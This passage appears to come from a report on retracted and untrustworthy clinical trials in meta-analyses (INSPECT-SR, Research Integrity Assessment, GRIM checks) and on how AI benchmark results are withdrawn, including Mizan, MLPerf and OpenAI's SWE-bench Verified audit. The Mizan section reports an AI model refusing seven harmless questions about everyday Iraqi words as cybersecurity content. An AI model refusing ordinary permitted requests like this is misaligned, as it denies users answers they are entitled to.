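Much of the contrast comes from the choice of measure. An estimate can easily stay inside the old interval even when the conclusion changes. With the invented drug trial, the new estimate of 0.98 is still between 0.70 and just under 1.00, although the benefit has vanished. In a fixed-effect analysis, a study with a fifth of the weight can move the estimate outside the interval only if its result is at least about 3.9 standard errors from the rest, a gap that chance alone would produce less than once in 10,000 comparisons. Someone inventing a trial has good reason to choose a less conspicuous result, because the trial has to get past peer reviewers.

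An average near 100% can also hide large changes. Fanelli and colleagues averaged ratios that ranged from about 48% to 270% on a logarithmic scale, where a halved effect and a doubled one cancel out.

On the measures they share, the studies differ less than their headline figures suggest. Graña Possamai and colleagues found a slightly higher proportion of changes of at least 50% than Xu and colleagues did, though apparently from a smaller base. Prescrire International's *Retracted articles continue to do harm* (2026) reports 12 such changes, which is 19% of about 64, so the percentage seems to cover only each review's main results. The editorial also reports that 18 meta-analyses changed statistical significance. For 18 out of 166, a simple 95% interval runs from about 7% to 16%, and it would be wider if it allowed for several meta-analyses coming from the same review. The true rate in those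 journals might therefore be close to the one in Xu and colleagues' much larger sample.

Differences between the samples could explain the rest. Xu and colleagues included every eligible meta-analysis in a review, even subgroup analyses, which usually contain fewer trials. Fanelli and colleagues took only the first meta-analysis in each paper that used the retracted study, and 49 of their 50 meta-analyses had only one retracted study to remove. Graña Possamai and colleagues found 61 reviews but left out 11 that had already been corrected or retracted. If journals deal with the most damaged reviews first, the remaining 50 would understate the problem.

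The journals differed too. Cochrane groups produced 36 of the 50 reviews, but only 16.8% of the meta-analyses that Xu and colleagues considered. Cochrane's methods are strict, so its reviews might hold up better. Fanelli and colleagues saw effects overstated more in journals with lower impact factors, but the trend was too weak to rule out chance.

Statistical significance and the old interval don't fully show whether a changed estimate matters to a doctor. Cochrane's *Guidance document to accompany flowchart to determine the impact of a study/studies* points out that a new estimate can stay inside the old interval and still matter when converted into numbers of patients. If 10% of untreated patients die, a risk ratio of 0.84 for the invented drug means that doctors must treat about 62 patients to prevent one death, while a ratio of 0.98 means they must treat about 500. A drug with serious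 side effects might be worth giving in the first case but not in the second.

Graña Possamai and colleagues found that retracted studies had made some result in the abstract incorrect in 68% of the reviews they examined. They judged that removing those studies would have changed the abstract's findings in a clinically meaningful way in 14% (seven reviews). Of the figures here, the 14% probably comes closest to what a reader wants to know, but it rests on seven reviews and on the researchers' opinion of what counts as meaningful.

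Researchers have not agreed on how much of the data must come from problematic studies before the pooled result changes meaningfully. Cochrane's guidance mentions one group that saw a meaningful impact once such studies supplied 15% of the data, and another that judged the risk greatest above 30%. These thresholds are easy to apply, but the shift rule also depends on how far a study's result differs from the rest. Removing a retracted trial with 30% of the weight doesn't change the estimate if its result agrees with the other trials, while removing one with 10% can change it a great deal if its result is very different.

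### Would removing a sound trial do the same?

All these percentages compare a meta-analysis with and without its retracted trials. Removing trials leaves less data, so some results would lose significance whichever trials were removed. In a fixed-effect analysis, a result with a P value between about 0.03 and 0.05 becomes non-significant when a trial with a fifth of the weight is removed, even if that trial agreed exactly with the others.

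The BMJ, which published Xu and colleagues' study, also posted a response from a researcher whose team has flagged around 1,000 problematic papers in women's health. The researcher writes that a 16% change in significance "might be expected" with fewer trials, but finds the changes in direction and size much more worrying. This seems to give direction and size too much weight. Removing almost any trial can move a pooled risk ratio from 1.01 to 0.99, which counts as a change in direction but has no practical importance.

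*Exclusion of trials with no events in both arms from meta-analyses*, a Cochrane conference abstract, gives a rough idea of how often removing trials for reasons unrelated to retraction changes pooled results. It describes 442 meta-analyses containing trials in which nobody in either group had the event under study, such as death. Leaving those trials out changed the significance of 41 meta-analyses (9.3%) and the direction of eight (1.8%). The 9.3% is not far below the 11% that Graña Possamai and colleagues found, but the 1.8% is well below the 8.4% that Xu and colleagues found for direction. However, trials without events provide very little information about a treatment, and the meta-analyses that contain them concern rare outcomes, so removing more informative trials could change more results or fewer.

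*Fragility Index of Meta-analyses* counts the smallest number of patients whose outcomes would have to be different for a meta-analysis to gain or lose statistical significance. In *Reverse fragility index shows high fragility in Cochrane meta-analyses*, Sharifan, Harrod and colleagues (2026) found that results that narrowly missed significance, with P values from 0.05 to 0.20, were highly fragile too. This is relevant because Xu and colleagues also counted meta-analyses that became significant after retracted studies were removed.

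A fair test would compare how often removing a retracted trial changes the result with how often removing a similar but sound trial from the same meta-analysis does. The difference between the two rates would be the part attributable to retraction. In the invented example, removing a sound trial with the same weight of 25 and a log risk ratio of −0.02, while keeping the retracted one, gives a risk ratio of 0.81 with an interval from 0.66 to 0.98. This result is still significant, so the benefit disappears when the retracted trial is removed because of what that trial reported, not just because of its size.

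None of the three studies made this comparison, and no one else appears to have published it. It should not be very difficult, because Xu and colleagues have put their core datasets online, and the software that removed the retracted trials could also remove other trials of similar weight.

Comparing kinds of retraction is the closest thing so far to a test of whether bad data distort meta-analyses. Journals retract some papers because the data are wrong or invented, and others for reasons such as plagiarism or a missing ethics approval, which don't necessarily make the results false. If bad data distort meta-analyses, removing papers retracted for bad data should change the pooled results more than removing the others.

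Fanelli and colleagues compared 25 meta-analyses in which the retraction concerned data, methods or results with 25 in which it had other causes. The original effect averaged 106.8% of the recalculated one in the first group, so those retracted studies had tended to inflate effects. In the second group it averaged 90.9%, so they had tended to shrink them. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (P = 0.027) but not robust. Dropping two extreme cases cut it by about half and made it non-significant. It almost disappeared when the team stopped inverting risk and odds ratios below 1, which they had done so that exaggeration would have the same direction in every meta-analysis.

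Xu and colleagues have far more data for the same comparison, but their published figures for it look wrong. For the 1,017 meta-analyses whose retracted trials had no data problems, they report changes in direction in 8.0%, in significance in 16.0% and in size in 15.7%. They report the same percentages, with identical confidence intervals, for meta-analyses of treatment benefits, a different group more than three times as large. The smaller group should have noticeably wider intervals, so somebody probably copied the benefit figures into the wrong place. The responses posted by The BMJ include no correction or mention of the duplication. Until the journal or the team clears this up, the figures can't be used to argue that the reason for a retraction makes no difference.

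Even a proper comparison would not show whether removing retracted trials brings the pooled estimate closer to the truth. *Do decisions about outliers and influential effects matter?* (2026), a study of how different ways of handling extreme results affect 358 behavioural-science meta-analyses, points out that a changed conclusion is not necessarily a better one. There is at least an independent reason to remove retracted trials, but whether the new estimate is more accurate depends on the trials that remain.

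### When removal takes out too much or too little

Retracted trials also affect some subjects more than others, which averages over thousands of meta-analyses don't show. *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions*, which examined Xu and colleagues' cohort, reports that a small number of authors account for a significant proportion of retracted trials. Such authors often work on a few narrow subjects, where their trials can make up much of the evidence. Kataoka and colleagues describe an investigation of one suspect osteoporosis research group. Removing that group's questionable trials would probably have changed the findings of about a third of the reviews and guidelines that used them.

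A single large trial can also affect many meta-analyses. The US Food and Drug Administration found falsified data in a trial of apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, and other researchers later recalculated 22 meta-analyses that had included the trial. Fanelli and colleagues report that the results of 10 changed. A later paper, *The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications*, gives the share as more than half, but 10 of 22 is 45%. The later paper also mentions a meta-analysis of ivermectin for COVID-19 that no longer showed fewer deaths after two publications were removed.

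The apixaban case shows why such recalculations should be read with caution. Investigators had traced the fabrication to one clinical site in China, and the trial's benefit remained statistically significant when they excluded all the Chinese data. Removing the whole trial therefore discarded much apparently sound evidence along with the fabricated data, and some of the 10 changes may reflect that loss. The 22 meta-analyses also covered the same question or very similar ones, so they are closer to a single case than to 22 independent ones.

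Removing retracted studies probably excludes too few trials more often than too many. In 2019, researchers raised concerns with journals about 172 trials by one group, and they later described the outcome in another response to The BMJ. More than five years after the reports, journals had retracted only 22 of the 157 trials that a major citation index covers, although the concerns were similar for all of them. Reviews, guidelines and consensus statements had cited the 22 retracted trials 289 times and the other 135 trials 1,989 times.

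Removing only the retracted trials from a meta-analysis leaves in any fabricated trials that haven't been retracted. Suppose the hypothetical meta-analysis had contained two fabricated trials, each with a log risk ratio of −0.80 and a weight of 25. The pooled risk ratio would have been 0.76, with an interval from 0.64 to 0.89. If the journal retracts only one of them, the recalculated risk ratio is 0.84, which is inside the original interval and still statistically significant. The result would count as robust by every measure used in these studies, even though the sound trials alone give a risk ratio of 0.98.

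## How do reviewers screen for retracted and untrustworthy studies?

Reviewers can find out in a minute or two whether a journal has retracted a study. Spotting an untrustworthy study that no journal has retracted takes much longer, because reviewers have to examine its registration, ethics approval, authors and numbers. These trustworthiness checks test whether the study took place as described and whether its data are believable. The easiest checks find few of the untrustworthy studies, and the most revealing check requires data that reviewers rarely have.

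### Looking up retractions

The main place to look for retractions is the Retraction Watch database, which lists more than 55,000. Crossref, which registers permanent identifiers for journal articles, acquired the database in 2023, and anyone can now download the data or connect software to it (Mo, Arora and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*). Reviewers only need to match the identifiers of their included studies against the list, and some reference managers, including Zotero, do this automatically.

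Reviewers should repeat the lookup just before publication. By then they have a final list of included studies, so it takes little time. They should also look for expressions of concern, but Cochrane warns that these are harder to find because databases don't index all of them.

In *Impact of a Research Integrity Assessment (RIA) of Randomized Controlled Trials*, Weibel, Meybohm and colleagues (2026) had pairs of assessors screen 206 COVID-19 studies that systematic reviews had included as randomised trials. Each assessor spent little more than a minute per study looking for retractions and expressions of concern. The two assessors still disagreed about 10 of the 206 studies, so having a second person repeat the lookup is worthwhile.

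The lookup found only eight retracted trials among the 206. It can't find a bad trial that no journal has acted on, and journals often don't act on complaints. Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz, who blogs as Health Nerd, reports in *How Do We Deal With Seriously Problematic Research?* (2026) that he has posted about a hundred public comments on papers, many describing very serious problems, and that fewer than 10% have led editors to act.

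If reviewers wait for a retraction, an untrustworthy trial can affect patients in the meantime. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence reversed a recommendation on the Fetal Pillow, a device used in caesarean births, after a journal retracted a trial of it. Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (*INSPECT-SR*, 2025) note that the trial appears to contain statistical anomalies, some of them in the abstract. They think a trustworthiness assessment might have stopped the trial from influencing the recommendation before it was retracted.

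### INSPECT-SR

INSPECT-SR is a set of 21 checks for judging whether a randomised trial is trustworthy. The BMJ published it on 24 September 2026. Cochrane has endorsed it for its own reviews, according to its announcement *New tool helps researchers spot problematic trials before they distort evidence*.

Wilkinson and colleagues refined 76 possible checks to 69. They then surveyed experts in two rounds, showing everyone a summary of the first-round scores before the second. In the second round, at least 80% of the 134 participants rated 29 checks as clearly useful. After further meetings, 21 checks remained, in four domains.

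| Domain | Checks | What reviewers look for |
|---|---|---|
| Notices after publication | 3 | A retraction; an expression of concern or similar notice; such notices on the team's other studies |
| Conduct, governance and transparency | 5 | Problems with ethics approval; late or missing registration; conflicts between the paper and its registration; implausible recruitment; methods that don't fit the team's resources |
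| Text and figures | 2 | Copied or out-of-place text and tables; manipulated or duplicated figures |
| Results | 11 | Participants who don't fit the entry criteria; implausible group sizes, baseline data, dropout or outcomes; conflicts between figures, tables and text; participant numbers that don't add up; impossible means or variances; statistical errors; other contradictions; different accounts of the trial in other papers |

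Reviewers answer each check "yes", "no", "unclear" or "not applicable", with "yes" indicating a possible problem. They then judge whether they have no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns about the domain, without using a formula. A single "yes" may be enough to decide the judgement, as it usually is for a retraction, but a late registration might be only one point to weigh.

The overall judgement should be at least as severe as the judgement for the worst domain. A trial with "some concerns" in three domains therefore gets "some concerns" or, if the reviewers think the problems are serious in combination, "serious concerns". Reviewers can stop as soon as they reach "serious concerns", which is why the quick and decisive checks come first.

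Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that two reviewers, at least one of whom knows the subject, assess every eligible trial independently, and that they ask the trial's authors about anything unclear. They also recommend excluding trials that raise serious concerns, and running the meta-analysis with and without any trial that raises only some concerns.

Assessing a trial's risk of bias is a separate step, and reviewers doing it take the published description as true. A fabricated trial can get an excellent rating if its report describes perfect randomisation and complete follow-up. Reviewers should therefore use INSPECT-SR before assessing bias or extracting data, which also saves them from doing that work on trials they will exclude.

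Weibel and colleagues' COVID-19 study supports the distinction between risk of bias and integrity. Among trials that passed their integrity checks, 37.7% had a low risk of bias and 23.0% had a high risk. Among those that did not pass, the figures were 30.3% and 21.4%. A bias rating would have been almost useless for predicting which trials passed.

Reviewers can use INSPECT-SR with only the paper and related public documents, such as the trial's registration. It was designed for health trials, but Kirkham describes it in *INSPECT-SR Guidance* as useful in other fields too.

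### The Research Integrity Assessment and ivermectin

Ivermectin, a drug for parasites, attracted enormous interest as a COVID-19 treatment after small trials suggested that it greatly reduced deaths. Several of those trials turned out to be fabricated and others had serious errors, according to the Liverpool School of Tropical Medicine's *Ivermectin for COVID-19 review update*. Cochrane had already published a review of the drug in 2021. *Identifying and managing problematic trials*, by Weibel, Popp and colleagues, describes the Research Integrity Assessment (RIA), a set of checks they developed before updating the review. The RIA is shorter and stricter than INSPECT-SR.

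Reviewers go through six domains in order and stop if a trial fails one. They can include a trial, exclude it, or hold it as "awaiting classification" while they ask its authors for information. The table shows how many trials reviewers excluded at each domain in the ivermectin review and in the later COVID-19 study. The last column gives the two assessors' agreement in the later study as a kappa score, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

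| Domain | What reviewers check | Excluded, of 25 ivermectin trials | Excluded, of 206 COVID-19 studies | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraction | Retractions and expressions of concern | 1 | 8 | 0.75 |
| Registration | Whether the team registered the trial before enrolling anyone | 9 | 51 | 0.53 |
| Ethics | A named committee, an approval number and written consent | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Authors | Whether the authors' number and locations fit the trial | 0 | 0 | 0.52 |
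| Methods | Whether the trial was properly randomised | 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Results | Whether the results are plausible and consistent | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

In the ivermectin review, the team excluded 11 of the 25 trials (44%), put three on hold and included 11. Seven of the excluded trials were among the 14 in the original review.

The key messages of Cochrane's ivermectin review hardly changed between 2021 and its update, although Mo and colleagues write that the exclusions materially shifted the review's results and conclusions. The 2021 message, reproduced in Evidence4Health's *Cochrane Review* (2021), was that Cochrane's team found "no evidence to support the use of ivermectin" and that the evidence was limited. The updated message in Cochrane's *Ivermectin for preventing and treating COVID-19* is almost the same, except that the evidence had "improved slightly". One reason is that most of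 the trials that journals later retracted did not meet the original review's strict entry criteria.

The checks made a much bigger difference to another group's review of ivermectin. Its 12 pooled trials gave a risk ratio for death of 0.50 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.88), suggesting that the drug halved deaths. When Weibel and colleagues applied the RIA, only one of the 12 trials passed. That trial gave a risk ratio of 0.33, but its interval, from 0.01 to 8.05, was too wide to show whether the drug reduced deaths, increased them or had no effect.

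The registration rule caused most exclusions in both projects. Weibel and colleagues argue that registries are supposed to get written confirmation from a third party that a trial exists, and that early registration can expose problems before the results are known. But a team that registers late may still have run a genuine trial. Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that there is no empirical evidence that accepting only trials registered in advance keeps out all untrustworthy ones. The rule is also hard to apply to older subjects, where many trials predate registries.

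In the larger study, 57 of the 206 studies (28%) raised no concern. Another 79 were left awaiting classification, most often because of doubts about ethics approval, and 11 were not randomised trials. The median number of usable trials per review fell from 11 to 3. The team could recalculate the main result of 20 meta-analyses, and the interpretation changed in nine. Usually the estimate became less certain or no trials remained, and the direction rarely changed.

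### Testing the numbers

Reviewers can also check whether a trial's published numbers are possible. The simplest test, GRIM ("granularity-related inconsistency of means"), works for data that come in whole numbers, such as points on a questionnaire.

Suppose a paper reports that 23 patients had an average depression score of 7.37. If patients can only score whole points, their scores must add up to a whole number. Multiplying 7.37 by 23 gives 169.51, so the real total would have to be 169 or 170. But 169 ÷ 23 rounds to 7.35 and 170 ÷ 23 rounds to 7.39, so the reported average is impossible.

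An impossible average may still have an innocent explanation, such as a typing error or missing answers. If only 19 of the 23 patients filled in the questionnaire, a total of 140 gives an average of 7.37. Reviewers should therefore ask the authors before drawing conclusions. A paper with many impossible averages is more worrying than a paper with one.

GRIM works best on small trials. There are 100 possible two-decimal values between one whole number and the next, and the average of whole-number data from 23 patients can take only 23 of them. An invented average therefore has about a 23% chance of passing, and five invented averages have less than a 1 in 1,500 chance of all passing. With 80 patients, an invented average passes about 80% of the time. With 100 or more patients, every two-decimal average is possible, so the test can't detect invented ones.

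GRIMMER extends the test to standard deviations, which measure how much scores vary. Health Nerd describes how Matthew Jané and Kutenda Mvududu, who run the Audit Clinical Evidence project, used it on three trials of exercise for depression, all published in 2019 by one author. They found many impossible values, whatever sample size they assumed. The three papers also described the same participants, with no note of the overlap. Reviews that included these trials have been cited more than 800 times in total, and 22 guideline documents have drawn on those reviews.

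The trials' results were also a warning sign. Exercise appeared to improve depression by about three standard deviations, whereas Ozempic reduces body weight by about one. Reviewers can notice an effect that large without special software.

Other tests use the table of baseline data, which describes the participants before treatment. If a trial is properly randomised, the groups differ at baseline only by chance. P values for the differences in age, weight and so on should be spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, with about a tenth below 0.1 and a tenth above 0.9. Many very low values suggest that the allocation was not random or that the data contain errors. Many very high values mean the groups are suspiciously alike, as they might be if someone made up the data.

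For example, suppose a trial reports five unrelated characteristics and all five P values are above 0.8. The probability of this is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. It would be higher if some of the characteristics were related, as height and weight are, because groups that match on one would tend to match on the other. Rounding in the published table can also distort the P values.

The anaesthetist John Carlisle applied a test of this kind to 5,087 trials. According to Mo and colleagues, about 1.6% of the unretracted trials had highly improbable baseline data. Some genuine trials will look strange by chance in a search that large, since a pattern with a probability of 1 in 1,000 should turn up about five times. The results are more persuasive when several improbable trials share an author. Carlisle's analysis picked out Joachim Boldt, Yoshitaka Fujii and Scott Reuben, who all have several retracted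 trials.

### Looking at each participant's data

Most of what could reveal a fabrication doesn't appear in published averages. An investigator who has a spreadsheet with one row per participant might find blocks of copied rows, repeating sequences of numbers, or measurements that follow an unnatural pattern.

Editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* examined spreadsheets of participant data for 153 trials submitted between 2017 and 2020. Mo and colleagues report that 44% contained false data and 26% contained fabricated data. These figures apply only to trials whose participant data the editors saw, but Wilkinson and colleagues cite the 26% as a share of all trials submitted to the journal. If the editors were more likely to request data when they were already suspicious, the share among all submissions would be lower. The figures also don't measure how many published trials are false, since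 a journal can reject false trials before publication.

Analysing individual participant data is probably the most powerful check, but reviewers seldom have the data. They depend on trial authors to share it, and someone who invented a trial has a strong reason to refuse. The analysis also takes time and statistical training. Wilkinson's group is developing INSPECT-IPD, an extension of INSPECT-SR for reviewers who do get the data.

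### Leave-one-out analysis

After these checks, reviewers can use the data they have already extracted to repeat the meta-analysis, leaving out one trial at a time. This leave-one-out analysis shows which trials influence the result most and so deserve the closest scrutiny. It does not show whether a trial is false, because a large genuine trial can also be very influential.

Cochrane gives a worked example from a review of antioxidants for women with fertility problems. The review pooled 37 trials to see whether antioxidants made pregnancy more likely, and journals later retracted four of those trials. The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of pregnancy with and without antioxidants. Values above 1 favour antioxidants.

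| Trial removed | Its own odds ratio | Pooled odds ratio without it (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.65 (1.43–1.89) |
| Badawy 2006 | 0.75 | 1.89 (1.62–2.19) |
| El Refaeey 2014 | 9.15 | 1.60 (1.39–1.84) |
| El Sharkwy 2019b | 5.62 | 1.56 (1.36–1.80) |
| Ismail 2014 | 82.05 | 1.52 (1.32–1.75) |
| All four | – | 1.47 (1.18–1.82) |

Removing Badawy 2006, the largest of the four retracted trials, makes antioxidants look better, while removing any of the other three makes them look worse. Cochrane therefore advises reviewers to judge the effect of removing all the retracted trials at once when a review contains several.

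A standard fixed-effect calculation (Peto's method) reproduces the table's figures for the four single removals to within rounding, but it gives about 1.55 for removing all four together, where the table gives 1.47. Cochrane may have used a different method for that last row. The pooled result favours antioxidants with either figure.

Ismail 2014 also shows why reviewers should look at individual results before pooling them. The trial reported 42 pregnancies among the 85 women who took carnitine and one among the 85 who took a placebo. A reviewer applying INSPECT-SR would probably have questioned that result long before the journal retracted the paper.

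### When a retraction comes after publication

Reviewers can do all this and still find, a year later, that a journal has retracted one of their included trials. Cochrane has a procedure for such cases. An editor first adds a note to tell readers that the review includes a retracted study and that an assessment is under way. The review's authors then work through a flowchart with six steps:

1. Confirm that the review used the study as evidence. If the authors only mentioned it in the introduction or discussion, they delete the mention at the next update.
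2. Check whether the review contains other retracted studies or studies with expressions of concern.
3. Work out how much of the data came from the retracted studies, and whether any main outcome depended on them alone.
4. Repeat the meta-analyses without them and look for changes in the direction or size of the effects.
5. Reassess how certain the remaining evidence is.
6. Decide whether the review's conclusions still hold.

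The decision requires judgement. If the conclusions hold, an editor replaces the first note with one that explains the effect of the retraction. If the editors no longer have confidence in the conclusions, they can retract the review, as COPE also advises. The authors can separately publish an update without the retracted studies.

The antioxidant review needed only a note. Retracted trials had no important effect on its main comparison, but one of them had supplied all the evidence on pregnancy and miscarriage for a comparison of two antioxidants, N-acetylcysteine and L-carnitine. Without that trial, the review has no studies that measured those outcomes for that comparison.

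This procedure starts only when someone notices the retraction, and journals rarely correct contaminated reviews. Reviewers who maintain a living review update it regularly as new evidence appears, so they have more chances to notice a retraction. Weibel and colleagues advise these reviewers to check every included trial, and every trial awaiting classification, for retractions and expressions of concern at each update. This protection ends when the updates stop, and readers can still rely on a retracted trial between updates.

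### Objections to the checks

The most practical objection to trustworthiness checks is that they take too much work. Forty people who tested INSPECT-SR needed a median of 45 minutes per trial. At that rate, two reviewers would spend about 30 hours in total checking 20 trials, before discussing any disagreements. The RIA took 21 to 27 minutes per trial in the COVID-19 study, but this excludes the time spent resolving "awaiting classification" cases. The team estimated that resolving one took two to three times as long as the initial assessment, mainly because they had to write to the trial's authors.

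Wilkinson and colleagues reply that their testers were new to the tool, and that reviewers can save time by stopping early or checking only a selection of the results. Mo and colleagues would go further and have software screen every trial, so that reviewers apply the full set of checks mainly to those it flags. This would save a lot of time, but trials with no obvious faults would get the least scrutiny, and a careful fabricator would produce that kind of trial. Wilkinson and colleagues want reviewers to assess every eligible trial, partly so that all authors are treated the same.

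The checks may also cast suspicion on honest researchers. Wilkinson and colleagues stress that INSPECT-SR does not test for fraud, since honest mistakes can also make a trial unusable, and that raising concerns about a trial is not an accusation. The RIA's developers tell reviewers to give authors the benefit of the doubt on the last three domains and a chance to answer questions.

The COVID-19 study shows that it is worth querying authors. The team sent 165 queries, received 35 replies and then cleared 28 trials. Many of the problems were evidently gaps in the paperwork, though authors with good answers may have been the most willing to reply. Authors had only two weeks to respond, plus a week after a reminder. If they didn't reply, their trial stayed out of the analysis, which affects the review in much the same way as excluding it. Mo and colleagues also warn against judging a trial by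 its authors' institution or country, which could penalise honest researchers in poorer countries.

Fabricated data can also pass every numerical check. Someone who generates realistic data for each imaginary patient and calculates the results correctly will produce possible averages, consistent tables and normal-looking baseline data. AI has made this easier, and fabricators can learn what to avoid from published lists of checks. The best defence is probably to check records that the fabricator doesn't control, such as a registration date or an ethics committee's files. Wilkinson and colleagues expect INSPECT-SR to detect and deter many more fake trials than it helps people create, but they say researchers still need to study this.

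Nobody knows how accurate the tools are, and this is the hardest objection to answer. In the INSPECT-SR test, 93% of users thought their own judgements were reasonable, but that doesn't show they were correct. Assessors using the RIA agreed least about whether results were plausible (kappa of only 0.12), the domain that bears most directly on whether the data are real.

Wilkinson and colleagues advise against using retractions as the standard for judging the tools' accuracy. Journals fail to retract many bad trials, so a tool may be right to flag a trial that hasn't been retracted. A better test would mix trials that investigators have proved false, for instance from hospital records or a confession, with trials that independent monitors observed. Reviewers could then apply the checks without knowing which trials were which, and researchers could count how many false trials they missed and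 how many real ones they wrongly flagged.

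## How are AI benchmark results withdrawn or found invalid?

When a journal retracts a trial, the notice covers one paper, but a failure in AI evaluation can affect less or more than that. An error in one evaluation run invalidates one model's score. If the benchmark itself is faulty, every score on it is in doubt, even when the run was done correctly. A paper can also report wrong results on a sound benchmark, and an organisation can withdraw its recommendation of a benchmark without anyone withdrawing a score.

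### Runs that went wrong

Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) describe in *Mizan* how they retracted two published runs from their public leaderboard of the same name, which ranks AI models on standard Arabic and the Iraqi dialect. Their charts showed two models scoring near zero in one of the two languages, although at least one of them did well in the other. Guessing on four-option questions gives the right answer about a quarter of the time, so a score near zero suggests a technical failure, such as answers that never arrived.

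Alseelawi and Aljumaily publicly retracted two runs on Mizan and tested the two models again. Every published run on Mizan has a certificate, a cryptographic fingerprint that lets anyone check that the score is unaltered. They revoked the certificates for the two runs but did not delete them, so anyone who looks up one of the old scores finds that it has been retracted.

Later they improved the testing software, reran all 27 models, and replaced the old runs on the leaderboard with the new ones. They call the old runs "superseded" rather than "retracted" because nothing had gone wrong with them. Overall scores changed by 0.5 points on average between the two rounds, and by about 1.2 at most, so technical failures too small to stand out on a chart are unlikely to have distorted the other scores. An error common to both rounds, such as a wrong answer key, would not show up in this comparison.

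A blank answer can be a refusal rather than a technical failure. In three separate runs, Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, gave no answer to seven questions about everyday Iraqi words, such as the word for "now". Anthropic's interface reported that the model had refused the questions as cybersecurity content. Alseelawi and Aljumaily kept the run and counted the seven as wrong, since a user would get the same refusals. But they report the refusals separately, because the model answered nearly all the other comprehension questions correctly and its low score reflects its refusals more than its ability in Iraqi Arabic.

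MLPerf, a group of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons, has an older and more formal procedure. It measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models, and has published results since 2018. Companies submit their own results and inspect each other's code before publication. A company that finds a violation files an objection citing the lines of code and the rule they break. If the review committee agrees, the submitter must fix the submission, move it to a division with looser rules or withdraw it. The committee can waive faults that change performance by less than 2%.

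Any MLCommons member can object to a published result that broke the rules if fixing it would reduce performance by more than 5%. At least four of the chairs screen the objection. If they take it up, an investigator with no conflict of interest writes a short report that includes the submitter's response. A result can also become invalid without an objection. A company may submit a "preview" of a system that isn't on sale yet, and MLPerf marks the preview invalid if the company doesn't submit the finished system in time with performance at least as good.

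MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* warns that published results are sometimes modified or invalidated, and links to a public log of the changes. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* also require anyone who quotes a result to give its identification number and the benchmark version. A reader of an old press release can therefore check whether the result is still valid, much as a reviewer can look up a journal article by its identifier.

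The weakness of this system is that competitors judge each other. Each company that submits results has a vote on the review committee, even on its own submission, and the committee's discussions are confidential. Rivals have good reason to look hard for faults, but they also have reason to object to sound results. The rules explicitly tell them not to argue over details to disqualify a competitor.

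### How SWE-bench works

Rerunning an evaluation can't fix a score if the benchmark itself is faulty. The best-documented example is SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the original 2023 version took its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task pairs a problem report, called an issue, with the code change that the project's developers made to solve it.

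The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the change. It then edits the code, and the grader runs two sets of tests:

- Some tests fail on the old code and pass once someone has solved the problem. These check whether the model's change works.
- Others pass both before and after the developers' change. These check that the model hasn't broken anything else.

The model has no access to the tests, and a task counts as solved only if the model's code passes all of them. This makes grading automatic and cheap. But the developers wrote many of the tests to check their own solution, so a different solution that works just as well can fail them.

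OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI selected 500 of them for a new version, SWE-bench Verified. San Joaquin and colleagues quote OpenAI's finding that 68.3% of the reviewed tasks had to be removed because of vague descriptions, unfair tests or other problems. AI companies soon began to report SWE-bench Verified scores routinely when they released new models.

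### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on the new version had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible. It selected 138 tasks that o3, one of its models, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

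They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the solution that the issue didn't mention. In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that the issue didn't ask for. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

One of the unfair tests comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. The issue was a request for the diagrams to show each variable's type. The developer who solved it wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the test file loads by name, but that name does not appear in the issue. A model that solves the problem without a function of that name fails, because the test file stops with an error before it checks any diagrams.

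In another task, from the mathematics package SymPy, the developers had fixed three problems with one function at once. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often solved the problem they were given but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the 500. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best model's 80.9%. Much of the slowdown could then have come from the benchmark.

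Yet some models passed tasks that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, and its written reasoning on one suggests training-data leakage. The tests in that task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't specified in the issue. The model's reasoning included the detail that the real project had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. This detail apparently came from the project's published release notes in the model's training data.

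To look for leakage more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, trying different approaches over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original solution or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini could recite details of the solution, including the line numbers. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, another model checked the strongest cases for this. OpenAI didn't publish a count of the tasks each model remembered, so the evidence shows that leakage occurred, but not how many points it added to any model's score.

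Unfair tests lower scores and leakage raises them, but the two effects don't simply cancel out, because together they can rank a less capable model above a more capable one. On the pylint task, a model that has memorized the name `get_annotation` passes, while a more capable model that wasn't trained on the solution may fail.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. Because OpenAI created this version of the benchmark, SWE-bench Verified is deprecated in the full sense. But OpenAI did not withdraw any earlier scores. It described the benchmark as a strong signal of progress in its early days, but did not say after what date or above what score readers should stop trusting it.

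### A recommendation withdrawn

In the same announcement, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI's supporting evidence was mainly about leakage. The same questioning had found fewer and milder cases with SWE-Bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete solution. OpenAI had not yet audited the new benchmark's tests as it had the old one's.

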